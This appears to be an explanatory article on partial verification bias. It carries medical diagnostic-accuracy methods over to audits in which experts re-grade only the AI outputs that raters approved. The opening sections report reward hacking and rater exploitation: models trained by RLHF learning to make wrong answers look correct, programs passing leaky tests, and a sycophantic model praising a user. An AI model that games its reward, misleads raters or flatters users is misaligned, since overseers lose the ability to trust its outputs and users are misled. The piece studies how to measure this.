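# Partial verification bias when only rater-approved model outputs are re-graded

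## Rater verdicts, expert re-grades and the rates they define

Partial verification bias is a distortion in estimates of a test's accuracy. It arises when only some of the tested cases get a definitive check, the test result influences which ones do, and the analyst treats the checked cases as if they were the full set. Medical statisticians have studied it since the 1970s. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* describes a typical case, prostate screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men with a blood level of prostate-specific antigen above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they have little information on how many men below it have cancer.

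The same arrangement occurs in the evaluation of AI systems. Ordinary raters approve or reject a language model's outputs. Experts then re-grade only the approved ones to find out how many were wrong.

### How approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique for building human judgement into an AI system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's judgements of its outputs, often as choices between two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model that predicts those judgements. Third, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A verdict of "approve" or "reject" simplifies those pairwise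 choices, but it is the form that an auditor can compare with a right answer.

Correctness affects RLHF training only through the rater's judgement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want (an output that experts without a time limit would find correct) from what they collect (one person's opinion, formed in a few minutes) and from what training optimises (an automatic imitation of that opinion). RLHF therefore assumes that raters recognise good performance, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) counts this among the method's strong assumptions. Where the assumption fails, a wrong answer that looks right earns as much reward as a correct one, and training makes both more likely. On a hard task, the plausible wrong answer may well be easier to produce.

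A programming experiment shows this happening, though with automated tests in place of the rater. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and training favoured the programs that scored better than the rest of their group. In 12 to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed the tests, every program that passed was wrong, so training reinforced only errors in those groups. The models already produced most of the characteristic errors that the researchers followed before training, and training with the weak tests selected for them.

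Judges that read and weigh an answer can have the same problem. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that a model optimised against an AI judge that has no reference answer can learn to make incorrect answers more convincing but no more accurate. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges. Lambert gives the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a public example, in which the model praised a user's claim to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert's explanation is that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

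Rater exploitation is the general failure in which training makes a model better at winning approval for wrong outputs. To demonstrate it, a study must show that raters approve a larger share of the wrong outputs after training than before, on comparable outputs. The claim is about this specific rate, and several other rates look similar.

### The verdict as a diagnostic test

Medical studies of diagnostic accuracy typically compare a new test, called the index test, with a definitive one, called the gold standard (Arifin and Yusof, 2025, *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*). Here the first-round rater's verdict is the index test and the expert re-grade is the gold standard. A positive result means that the rater approved the output, and the condition being tested for is that the output is correct.

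A positive verdict means that the rater approved the model's output, so a false positive is a wrong output that the rater approved. This usage can be confusing at first because a positive result in medicine is usually bad news.

Suppose that a model produces 1,000 outputs, 500 of them correct and 500 wrong. Raters approve 400 of the correct ones and 150 of the wrong ones. If experts re-grade all 1,000, they can fill in the whole table:

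| | Correct on re-grade | Wrong on re-grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by rater | 400 (true positives) | 150 (false positives) | 550 |
| Rejected by rater | 100 (false negatives) | 350 (true negatives) | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of these cells.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example | Medical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater false-positive rate | share of wrong outputs that raters approve | 150 / 500 = 30% | 1 − specificity |
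| Rater false-negative rate | share of correct outputs that raters reject | 100 / 500 = 20% | 1 − sensitivity |
| Wrong share among approved | share of approved outputs that are wrong | 150 / 550 = 27.3% | 1 − positive predictive value |
| Approved-and-wrong share | outputs both approved and wrong, as a share of all outputs | 150 / 1,000 = 15% | no standard name |

Here, sensitivity is the probability that a rater approves a correct output, which is 80%. Specificity is the probability that a rater rejects an incorrect output, which is 70%. The positive predictive value is the probability that an approved output is correct, which is 72.7%, because 400 of the 550 approved outputs are correct.

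The same 150 outputs are the numerator in three of the four fractions, which is why people confuse them. The names add to the confusion, because statisticians call the share of approved outputs that are wrong the "false discovery rate", which sounds like the "false-positive rate", the share of wrong outputs that are approved. In the example, the two rates are close only by coincidence, at 27.3% and 30%.

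To see how far apart they can move, give the same raters a better model. Let 800 of its 1,000 outputs be correct and 200 wrong, and keep the raters' habits exactly as they were. They approve 640 correct outputs and 60 wrong ones. The wrong share among approved drops to 60 out of 700, or 8.6%. Now give them a worse model, with 200 correct outputs and 800 wrong. They approve 160 correct and 240 wrong, and the wrong share among approved jumps to 60%. The false-positive rate was 30% throughout. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are correct, FPR the rater false-positive rate and FNR the rater false-negative rate, then

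wrong share among approved = FPR × (1 − p) / [FPR × (1 − p) + (1 − FNR) × p].

The wrong share among approved outputs therefore depends on both the model's quality and the raters' weaknesses, as does the approved-and-wrong share, which equals FPR × (1 − p). Measuring whether a model has become better at fooling its raters requires the false-positive rate by itself.

Published work does not always distinguish these rates. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against an AI verifier that marks which rubric items an answer meets, and compared its verdicts with those of three stronger AI models. They report "false-positive and false-negative rates" for each candidate verifier. For GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, these are 10.3% and 6.8%, with 82.9% agreement. The three figures add up to 100%, as do those for every other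 verifier listed, to within a tenth of a percentage point, which rounding would explain. The 10.3% must therefore be wrong approvals as a share of all verdicts, and the verifier's actual false-positive rate must be higher.

Their "exploitation rate" is a different measure, the wrong share among new approvals. It takes the rubric items that the verifier has newly credited since the previous checkpoint and gives the weighted fraction that all three stronger models reject. With the weaker verifier, it rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training run, and the reward from the stronger models levelled off while the verifier's kept growing. This share can rise because the verifier is letting more errors through or because the model has few genuine improvements left to make, and the ratio alone does not distinguish between the two.

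### How far the re-grade can stand for the truth

The definitions above take the expert's grade as correct. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calls a sensitivity or specificity "apparent" when researchers compute it against a fallible reference, because it then measures agreement with the reference, which may differ from accuracy about the underlying condition.

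Experts are fallible. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts ranked work from their own occupation and agreed with each other 71% of the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports much lower agreement among experts who rated AI responses on mental health. For how the responses handled boundaries, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.087. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

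Both results concern matters of quality, where there may be no single right answer. The two-by-two table suits tasks on which "correct" has a settled meaning, such as answering a question about a given text or writing a program that must return certain values. Even for these tasks, it is an assumption that the expert's grade is correct. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, explicitly assume that clinicians who read a patient's chart always establish the outcome correctly. A method that corrects partial verification bias under that assumption does not correct the experts' own errors.

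### Why auditors re-grade only the approvals

Expert time is expensive. The *GDPval* experts took over an hour on average for each comparison. At an hour per output, re-grading all 1,000 outputs in the example takes 1,000 hours, and re-grading only the approvals takes 550. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, ordinary human preference data costs roughly $1 or more per piece, sometimes above $10 per prompt, but an hour of a specialist's time costs more than that.

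Medical researchers save work in the same way, and often save far more. Tang and colleagues work with algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular outcome, such as a recurrence of breast cancer. The outcome is usually uncommon, so the algorithm flags few patients. Investigators often read the charts of all the flagged patients but only some or none of the others. With model outputs, raters may easily approve half or more, and then skipping the rejects saves at most half of the work. That saving explains part of the habit of skipping them, but probably not all of it.

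A better reason to re-grade only the approved outputs is that people use them. An approved answer goes to a customer or into a codebase, while a rejected one is normally not used. Wen and colleagues point out that people who recognise a bad output can prevent the harm by rejecting it. Somebody deciding whether to rely on approved work therefore needs the wrong share among approved, which can be measured by re-grading the approvals. One example is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It reports that project maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, a finding that does not require examining any changes that failed.

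Rater exploitation shows up as false approvals, all of which are among the approved outputs. False rejections seem less harmful. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* partly supports this view, reporting that systematic false negatives in a training signal tend to delay learning, whereas false positives that a model can exploit may leave it stuck at a poor level or make training collapse.

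Doctors reason similarly about whom to send for a definitive test. Arifin and Yusof note that patients who test positive are more likely to get the gold standard than those who test negative, because they presumably have the disease. The gold standard may also be invasive. In the data they use as a worked example, 2,688 patients had a heart scan and 471 went on to coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the arteries. Of the patients who had angiography, 427 had a positive scan and 44 had a negative one.

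### The missing row

Return to the 1,000 outputs, and let the experts re-grade the 550 approvals and nothing else. In statistical terms the verification probability, the chance that experts re-grade an output with a given verdict, is 100% for approvals and zero for rejections. The auditors now have this:

| | Correct on re-grade | Wrong on re-grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by rater | 400 | 150 | 550 |
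| Rejected by rater | ? | ? | 450 |
| Total | ? | ? | 1,000 |

A team that re-grades only the approved outputs can still calculate the share of approved outputs that are wrong (27.3%) and the share of all outputs that are both approved and wrong (15%), since both need only the top row and the grand total. It cannot calculate either of the raters' error rates. The false-positive rate is 150 divided by the number of all wrong outputs, and an unknown number of those are among the 450 rejects. The false-negative rate is the number of correct outputs that raters rejected divided by the number of all correct outputs, and both numbers are unknown because nobody re-graded the rejects. The 150 wrong approvals could come from raters who approve most wrong outputs or from raters who reject most of them.

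In practice, a few rejects have often been re-graded, as with the 44 heart patients. Filling in the bottom row with only those cases and calculating as usual gives a naive estimate, which is a rate computed from the re-graded cases alone as if they were the whole set. Medical researchers have often done this without noticing. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that the researchers did not recognise, and another review that found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

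When mostly positive cases get the gold standard, estimated sensitivity is usually too high and estimated specificity too low, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. For raters, this makes the false-negative rate look too low and the false-positive rate too high.

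## How selective re-grading distorts both error rates

### When experts re-grade no rejections

If an auditor treats the 550 re-graded approvals as the whole set, the naive false-positive rate is 100%, because raters approved all 150 wrong outputs in that set. The naive false-negative rate is 0%, because raters also approved all 400 correct ones.

Any raters would get these figures, because the data contain only approved outputs. If the raters had approved each output by coin flip, the experts would have received about 250 correct outputs and 250 wrong ones, and the naive rates would again be 100% and 0%. Raters who approved only one of the 500 wrong outputs would also get 100%, because that output would be the only wrong one the experts re-graded.

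The two figures also contradict each other. If raters approved 100% of the wrong outputs and rejected 0% of the correct ones, the 450 outputs they rejected could be neither wrong nor correct.

Medical researchers have published results close to this extreme. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen is a sign of appendicitis in children. The gold standard was what the surgeon found, so the study included only children who had an operation, a total of 1,366. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without. Kohn and colleagues conclude that the pain looks worthless as a sign in this study because a child almost had to have it to get the operation.

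The auditor still knows the approval rate, the share of approved outputs that are wrong, and the share of all outputs that are both approved and wrong. The only missing number is the total of wrong outputs in the whole set. If the auditor learned from another source that this total was 500, the false-positive rate would be 150 out of 500. The false-negative rate would be 100 out of 500, since raters approved 400 of the 500 correct outputs. Arifin and Yusof mention a correction for studies in which nobody with a negative test gets the gold standard, and it also requires an estimate of how common the disease is overall. The auditor can't get the equivalent estimate, the overall share of wrong outputs, from the approved outputs alone.

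### The wrong share among approved under another name

Few auditors would publish a false-positive rate of 100%. They are more likely to report 27.3%, the share of approved outputs that are wrong, as the false-positive rate. This mistake can seriously mislead research on rater exploitation. In the earlier example, where the model was better but the raters were unchanged, a developer who made this mistake would see the figure fall to 8.6% and wrongly announce that raters had become much harder to fool.

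Police work offers a real example with human judges. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, examined the research that American prosecutors commonly cite for the accuracy of officers trained to recognise drivers on drugs. One field study from 1986 highlighted that when these officers said a driver had taken drugs other than alcohol, blood tests confirmed it 94% of the time. But other officers had already arrested all 173 drivers in the sample and screened them for signs of drugs. The trained officers said all 173 had taken drugs, and blood tests found drugs in 162 of them (94%). Kane points out that officers who flipped a coin would also have been right 94% of the time when they said yes.

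The 94% is a positive predictive value. Kane concludes that nobody can calculate sensitivity or specificity from this study because the researchers left out the drivers whom officers had judged drug-free. Kane also notes that another of the three studies, done in a laboratory, described positive predictive value in a section headed "Specificity".

Half of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, so if raters approved outputs by coin flip, about 50% of the approved outputs would be wrong. The actual share is 27.3%, so the raters do better than chance. An auditor who has re-graded only the approved outputs cannot conclude even this, because they don't know that 50% of all outputs are wrong.

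An auditor might instead collect 100 outputs known to be correct and 100 known to be wrong, show them to raters, and count the mistakes. This gives both error rates directly, but the share of approved outputs that are wrong now depends on the auditor's decision to use equal numbers. Kohn and colleagues give a medical example, in which researchers compared 63 patients who had an abscess near the spine with 126 who did not. Three classic symptoms occurred together in five of the patients with an abscess and one of those without, and the researchers reported a positive predictive value of five in six, or 83.3%. That figure is reasonable only where a third of such patients have an abscess, a proportion the researchers created by choosing two comparison patients for each case.

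Some AI systems are now built so that experts see only the approvals. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study an AI verifier that screens AI-written solutions to hard mathematical problems. Solutions that pass go to human experts, and the verifier filters out the rest. Their goal is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, for instance 5%. They express the cost to the experts as the number of passed solutions to be read for each valid one found:

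reviews per valid solution = 1 + [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)],

where p is the share of solutions that are valid. This is the reciprocal of the positive predictive value. With the figures from the running example it comes to 550/400, or 1.375, and experts can read it straight off their own records.

The 5% limit applies to the false-negative rate, so experts who see only the solutions that pass cannot tell when it has been exceeded. Nie and colleagues could measure this rate because they tested their method on benchmarks with known solutions, where it sent experts 46% fewer invalid solutions on average than simpler methods based on voting. For real use, they suggest setting the verifier's threshold on a small sample or reusing one from similar problems. Both approaches are sensible, but if the new problems differ from the old ones and the verifier starts rejecting valid proofs, the experts'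 records will still show no valid solutions lost.

### When experts re-grade some of the rejections

In Arifin and Yusof's data, a few heart patients had their arteries examined despite a negative scan. The scan was positive in 195 of the 200 examined patients who had the disease and in 232 of the 271 who did not, so the naive sensitivity is 97.5% and the naive specificity is 14.4%. Taken literally, this means the scan gives a false positive in 86% of people without the disease. Part of that rate may reflect the scan's inaccuracy, and part comes from how patients were selected for examination.

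A short derivation shows how much the choice contributes. Let F be the true rater false-positive rate, v1 the verification probability of an approved output and v0 that of a rejected one. Suppose there are W wrong outputs. Raters approve F × W of them and reject (1 − F) × W. Experts then re-grade a fraction v1 of the wrong outputs that raters approved and a fraction v0 of the wrong outputs that raters rejected. The naive rate is the number of approved ones divided by the total, and W cancels:

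naive false-positive rate = F·v1 / [F·v1 + (1 − F)·v0].

The same steps work for the correct outputs. If M is the true false-negative rate, then

naive false-negative rate = M·v0 / [M·v0 + (1 − M)·v1].

Both formulas assume that, among outputs with the same rater verdict, experts are as likely to re-grade a wrong output as a correct one. Choosing at random which rejections to re-grade would ensure this.

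Now let the experts re-grade all 550 approvals and a random 20% of the 450 rejections, which is 90 outputs. On average they find this:

| | Correct on re-grade | Wrong on re-grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by rater | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| Rejected by rater and re-graded | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total re-graded | 420 | 220 | 640 |

The naive false-positive rate is 150/220, or 68.2%, when the true rate is 30%. The naive false-negative rate is 20/420, or 4.8%, when the true rate is 20%. The naive rates therefore make raters seem more likely to approve both bad and good outputs than they are.

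Other amounts of re-grading give the following, with all approvals re-graded throughout.

| Share of rejections re-graded | Number re-graded | Naive false-positive rate | Naive false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 225 | 46.2% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 90 | 68.2% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 45 | 81.1% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 9 | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Even re-grading half of the rejections leaves the naive false-positive rate more than half as high again as the true one.

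The formulas are simpler in terms of odds. The true odds that raters approve a wrong output are 30 to 70. Selective re-grading multiplies these odds by v1/v0, which is 5 in the main example, so they become 150 to 70 and the naive false positive rate is 68.2%. It divides the odds of a false negative by the same number. Only the ratio of the two verification probabilities matters, so re-grading half of the approvals and 10% of the rejections gives the same naive rates, on average, as re-grading all of the approvals and 20% of the rejections. A larger audit with the same split only reduces the random variation around 68.2%. If experts re-grade rejections more often than approvals, the ratio is below 1 and both biases change direction.

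Changes in the share of rejections re-graded can mislead anyone who tracks the naive false-positive rate over time. Suppose a developer re-grades 20% of the rejections for one model and, on a smaller budget, 10% for the next. The naive rate rises from 68.2% to 81.1% even if the raters and the model's behavior stay the same, and the increase would look just like rater exploitation.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives a medical example with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, so it is positive in 80 of the sick and 90 of the healthy. Doctors verify all 170 positive patients and 10% of the 830 negative ones. The 83 verified negatives are 2 sick patients and 81 healthy ones. The observed sensitivity is therefore 80/82, or 98%. The observed specificity is 81/171, or 47%, so the test appears to give a false alarm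 in more than half of healthy people, when the true rate is one in ten.

When raters are mostly right, selective re-grading distorts specificity far more than sensitivity, because the false-positive rate has more room to rise than the false-negative rate has to fall. A false-negative rate of 20% can fall by at most 20 percentage points, whereas a false-positive rate of 10% can rise by 90. In simulations by Tang and colleagues covering 162 scenarios, the naive estimates overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points and understated specificity by 38.1. This is a problem for studies of rater exploitation, which need the false-positive rate.

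The bias can also reverse the overall verdict on a test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes an invented screening programme with 500 patients, in which 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 40 of the 400 with normal scans have a biopsy. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan appears to miss 9% of cancers and give a false alarm in 42% of healthy people. Scaling the biopsy results up to the full size of each group changes these rates to 43% of cancers missed and 9% false alarms. If the same bias affected estimates of raters' errors, a developer would tell the raters to be stricter when their main fault was already that they rejected good work.

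Correction can change estimates from real data just as much. Alonzo re-analyses a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, all of whom had an ultrasound test of the heart under stress. Doctors then examined the arteries of 62.5% of those with a positive result and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Correction lowers the naive sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0% and raises the naive specificity from 65.0% to 94.4%. The corrected figures are rough because they rest on only 28 verified patients with a negative result, and the correction relies on the assumption that these patients were typical of all those who tested negative. However, Alonzo shows that no possible set of diagnoses for the unverified patients would produce the naive pair of values.

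In the running example, 90 rejections are re-graded and 360 remain unexamined. The naive analysis reports a false-positive rate of 68.2% and a false-negative rate of 4.8%. The first would be true if all 360 unexamined outputs were correct, because the total number of wrong outputs would then stay at 220. The second would be true if all 360 were wrong, so the two rates require contradictory assumptions.

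### How medicine recognised the problem

Alonzo traces the term "work-up bias" to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A work-up is the series of further examinations a doctor orders after a first result. Ransohoff and Feinstein described several faults in studies of diagnostic tests, including too narrow a range of sick and healthy people in the study population and a failure to read the test and establish the true diagnosis independently. They argued that avoiding such faults might have prevented the early optimism, and later disillusionment, about the carcinoembryonic antigen test (a blood test used for cancer) and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test (used for bacterial infection).

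Begg and Greenes formalized the problem statistically in *Biometrics* in 1983. They observed that researchers commonly estimated sensitivity and specificity from the verified cases alone, and warned that leaving out the unverified cases could seriously bias the results. They also pointed out that adjusting the estimates requires an assumption about how cases were selected for verification, which is true of every later method as well. Their own correction, which scales each verdict group back up to its full size, became standard.

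The practice continued after the explanation was published. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two further reviews. One found unrecognised verification bias in at least a third of 54 studies of children, and the other found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. The bias also has several names, which probably contributed to the problem. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists "referral", "ascertainment" and "work-up" bias as names for it.

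Doctors often have good reasons for leaving negative patients unverified. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a scan used to detect the spread of oesophageal cancer. A surgeon can biopsy a bright spot on the scan, but if the scan shows nothing, there is no site to biopsy. For blood clots in the lung, the best available examination is so invasive and risky that doctors now consider it unethical in low-risk patients. Sometimes the reason is unknown. In one prostate study, 145 of 1,000 men qualified for the definitive examination, and 54 of them never had it.

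None of these obstacles applies to a rejected model output. It is text or code, so an expert can grade it without harming anyone, as long as someone has saved it.

Checking rejected outputs by a different method from approved ones introduces another bias, which medical statisticians call differential verification bias. An AI audit would have this bias if experts graded the approved outputs and an automatic grader handled the rejected ones. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of elbow injuries in which patients who could not straighten the arm had an X-ray. The rest were to be phoned 7 to 10 days later and X-rayed only if their answers gave cause for concern. The researchers pooled the two kinds of result as if they were equivalent. When de Groot and colleagues re-analysed the data using X-rays alone, the chance that a patient with a negative test had no fracture was lower than the study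 had claimed, and below the 97% that doctors wanted. They advise reporting the results separately for each standard.

### Why predictive values survive

In the example with 90 re-graded rejections, the wrong share among approved outputs is still 150/550, or 27.3%. If experts re-graded only a random tenth of the approvals, they would find about 15 wrong outputs among 55, so the share would stay the same on average. The verification probability v1 cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. Likewise, experts find 20 correct outputs among the 90 rejections they re-grade, or 22.2%, which matches the 100 correct outputs among all 450 rejections.

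Selective re-grading can distort both error rates because each combines outputs that raters approved with outputs that they rejected, and experts sample these two groups at different rates. The wrong outputs, for example, include some from each group.

Alonzo's 1,000 patients confirm this. The positive predictive value is 47% with everyone verified and 47% with the partial data, and the negative predictive value is 98% in both cases. (These happen to match the biased specificity of 47% and the biased sensitivity of 98%, but only by coincidence.)

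The odds ratio, which uses both groups, is also unaffected by selective re-grading. It divides the odds that a correct output wins approval by the odds that a wrong output does. In the full table it is (400/100)/(150/350), or 9.3. With 20% of the rejections re-graded it is (400/20)/(150/70), again 9.3, because the ratio v1/v0 inflates both odds equally. The odds ratio can therefore show whether raters distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones at all, but not whether the false-positive rate or the false-negative rate is high, since many combinations of the two give 9.3.

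In a 2026 hospital study, *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, 71% of patients who tested positive for hidden blood in the stool had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those who tested negative. The researchers analysed the verified patients alone, applied the Begg–Greenes correction, and then filled in the missing diagnoses by statistical modelling. No method showed a significant association between the test and disease. This agreement offers limited reassurance because, if association means the odds ratio, the simple form of the Begg–Greenes correction leaves the estimate unchanged. The researchers say they cannot exclude a modest association, as the verified colonoscopy group had only 39 patients.

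Predictive values can become biased when anything besides the verdict influences which cases get checked. De Groot and colleagues give the example of doctors who use a patient's history as well as the test result to decide whether to examine the arteries. Suppose 250 of the 550 approved outputs answer hard questions, and 110 of these are wrong. The other 300 answer easy questions, and 40 of these are wrong. An auditor worried about the hard questions has experts re-grade all 250 of those answers and a random 60 of the easy ones. They find about 110 + 8 = 118 wrong outputs among 310, so the share of approved outputs that are wrong appears to be 38.1%, although the true share is still 27.3%.

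The auditor can correct this if someone recorded which questions were hard. The experts' results give the share of wrong answers for hard questions and for easy ones, and weighting these shares by 250 and 300 recovers the 27.3%. If the experts chose answers that looked suspicious and nobody recorded why, there are no groups to weight. Audits that start from users' complaints have the same problem, since users are more likely to complain about wrong answers.

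Re-grading only approved outputs also makes the wrong share among them less reliable, although this is the one measure that seems unaffected. Experts who see only approved outputs can easily work out that a rater has already accepted each one. Kohn and colleagues warn that reviewers who know the result of the first test tend to agree with it, a concern Ransohoff and Feinstein also raised in 1978. Experts who lean towards the rater's verdict will pass some wrong outputs, so the measured share will be too low. Telling them to look for the raters' mistakes could make it too high. Adding some rejected outputs, without labels, would hide the rater's verdicts and begin to fill the missing row for rejected outputs.

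## The Begg–Greenes correction and its relatives

When an auditor re-grades a random sample from each verdict group, the share of wrong outputs in the sample matches, on average, the share in the whole group. The auditor also knows how many outputs raters approved and how many they rejected. The Begg–Greenes correction uses these facts to estimate the full table.

### Deriving the correction

Written as a fraction of probabilities, the rater false-positive rate is

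FPR = P(approved and wrong) / P(wrong).

Raters either approved or rejected each wrong output, so the denominator splits in two:

P(wrong) = P(approved and wrong) + P(rejected and wrong).

The probability that an output is both approved and wrong equals the share of outputs that raters approved, multiplied by the wrong share among them. The same holds for rejections. Substituting these products gives Bayes' rule, where the vertical bar means "given":

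FPR = P(approved) × P(wrong | approved) / [P(approved) × P(wrong | approved) + P(rejected) × P(wrong | rejected)].

The auditor can estimate everything on the right-hand side. The shares approved and rejected come from all 1,000 outputs, and the wrong share in each verdict group comes from the members of that group that experts re-graded. Write A and R for the numbers approved and rejected, and a and r for the wrong shares found on re-grading. Then

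FPR = A·a / (A·a + R·r)

FNR = R·(1 − r) / [R·(1 − r) + A·(1 − a)].

In the running example, where 20 of the 90 re-graded rejections were correct, scaling each group up to its full size gives this:

| Rater's verdict | Re-graded | Wrong share found | Full group | Estimated wrong | Estimated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 550 | 27.3% | 550 | 150 | 400 |
| Rejected | 90 | 77.8% | 450 | 350 | 100 |

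The corrected false-positive rate is 150/500, or 30%, and the corrected false-negative rate is 100/500, or 20%. Both match the true rates, whereas the naive estimates were 68.2% and 4.8%. A real sample of 90 would rarely contain exactly 20 correct outputs, so a real correction would only approximate these rates.

Arifin and Yusof give a formula for how near. Let c, w and m be the numbers of correct, wrong and re-graded outputs in a verdict group, with subscript 1 for approvals and 0 for rejections, and let N be the total number of outputs. The standard error of the corrected false-positive rate is

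FPR × (1 − FPR) × √[N/(A·R) + c1/(w1·m1) + c0/(w0·m0)].

In the example, this standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25.5% to 34.5%. Re-grading all 450 rejections would have narrowed it only to about 26% to 34%. The 95% interval for the false-negative rate is wider, from 13.5% to 26.5%, because that rate depends heavily on the 20 correct outputs found among the rejections.

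### Few rejections re-graded, or none

The correction needs r, the number of wrong outputs found among the re-graded rejections divided by the number of rejections re-graded. An auditor who has re-graded only approvals cannot calculate r because both numbers are zero, so the correction cannot remove the bias from an approved-only audit. A spreadsheet that enters zeros for the missing row would return the same uninformative figures as the naive calculation.

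Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) came very close to this situation in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. They analysed a prostate cancer study in which 403 men each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. Doctors recommended a biopsy to any man with at least one positive result. Under the study design, the 221 men who tested negative on all three would not have a biopsy, but one did because a computer program that also read the MRI scans had flagged a lesion. Day and colleagues point out that the correction works on these data only because of his biopsy.

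The only biopsy among the 221 men must have found no significant cancer, since the corrected total for all 403 men is only 18 cases. If it had found one, the correction would have assigned cancer to all 221, and the estimated sensitivity of MRI would have fallen from 88% to about 7%. A single biopsy can't support a 95% interval as narrow as the published 98% to 100% for the chance that a man with a negative MRI has no significant cancer.

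Corrected estimates from larger samples can be fragile too. In Cronin and Vickers's hypothetical screening programme, the corrected sensitivity is 57% when five of the 40 people who have a biopsy after a normal scan have cancer. It is 77% with two cancers, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They also found a published study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Doctors had examined 122 of its 435 participants with the gold standard and found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

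The same thing would happen to raters' false-negative rate if experts re-graded only nine of the 450 rejections. If they found seven wrong outputs and two correct ones, the corrected estimates would match the true false-positive rate of 30% and false-negative rate of 20%. With eight wrong and one correct, the corrected false-negative rate would be 11%, and with six wrong and three correct, it would be 27%. The false-positive rate would change less, to 27% or 33% respectively. This is somewhat reassuring for studies of rater exploitation, but it holds only while most rejected outputs are wrong.

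### What missing at random requires

The derivation makes one assumption, that the share of wrong outputs is the same among re-graded rejections as among all rejections, and likewise for approvals. Statisticians say the missing grades are "missing at random", which means that, given what the auditor recorded, whether experts re-graded an output does not depend on whether it is correct. Outputs can still have different chances of being re-graded, and experts may re-grade approvals far more often than rejections, because the auditor has recorded the verdict and the correction allows for it.

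The rater's verdict is often not the only influence on which outputs are re-graded. Suppose raters also recorded how sure they were. They were unsure about 150 of the 450 outputs they rejected, 70 of which were in fact correct, and confident about the other 300, 30 of which were correct. The auditor thinks the unsure rejections are more interesting and sends experts 60 of them, plus 30 of the confident ones.

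| Rejected outputs | Full group | Re-graded | Found correct | Estimated correct in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater unsure | 150 | 60 | 28 | 70 |
| Rater confident | 300 | 30 | 3 | 30 |

Experts find 31 correct outputs among the 90 re-graded rejections. An auditor who ignores confidence would scale this up to 155 correct outputs among all 450 rejections and report a false-positive rate of 33.7% and a false-negative rate of 27.9%. Scaling the two confidence groups separately gives 70 + 30 = 100 correct outputs, which recovers the true rates of 30% and 20%. The assumption is now weaker, since the re-graded outputs have to be typical only of outputs with the same verdict and confidence level.

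Confidence causes bias because it is related to both correctness and the chance of a re-grade. A variable related to only one of the two can be left out. Task type would often be related to both, since auditors may favour hard tasks and models make more mistakes on them. Output length might be too, because experts with little time may avoid long outputs, which offer more room for errors. The reward-model score might also be related to both, especially if an auditor looking for exploitation picked high-scoring outputs. The auditor needs these variables for every output, including those not re-graded, so someone has to record them when the raters grade the outputs.

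Adding variables quickly reduces the number of re-grades in each group. Three levels of confidence, four task types and two bands of length divide the rejections into 24 groups, so 90 re-grades average fewer than four per group. Some groups will have none, which again causes division by zero. The usual remedy is logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a correct output from all the variables at once and so uses data from other groups to estimate each one. Arifin and Yusof also describe a method that estimates each case's probability of verification from its recorded features, then sorts cases with similar probabilities into a few groups.

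### Two corrections from hospital data

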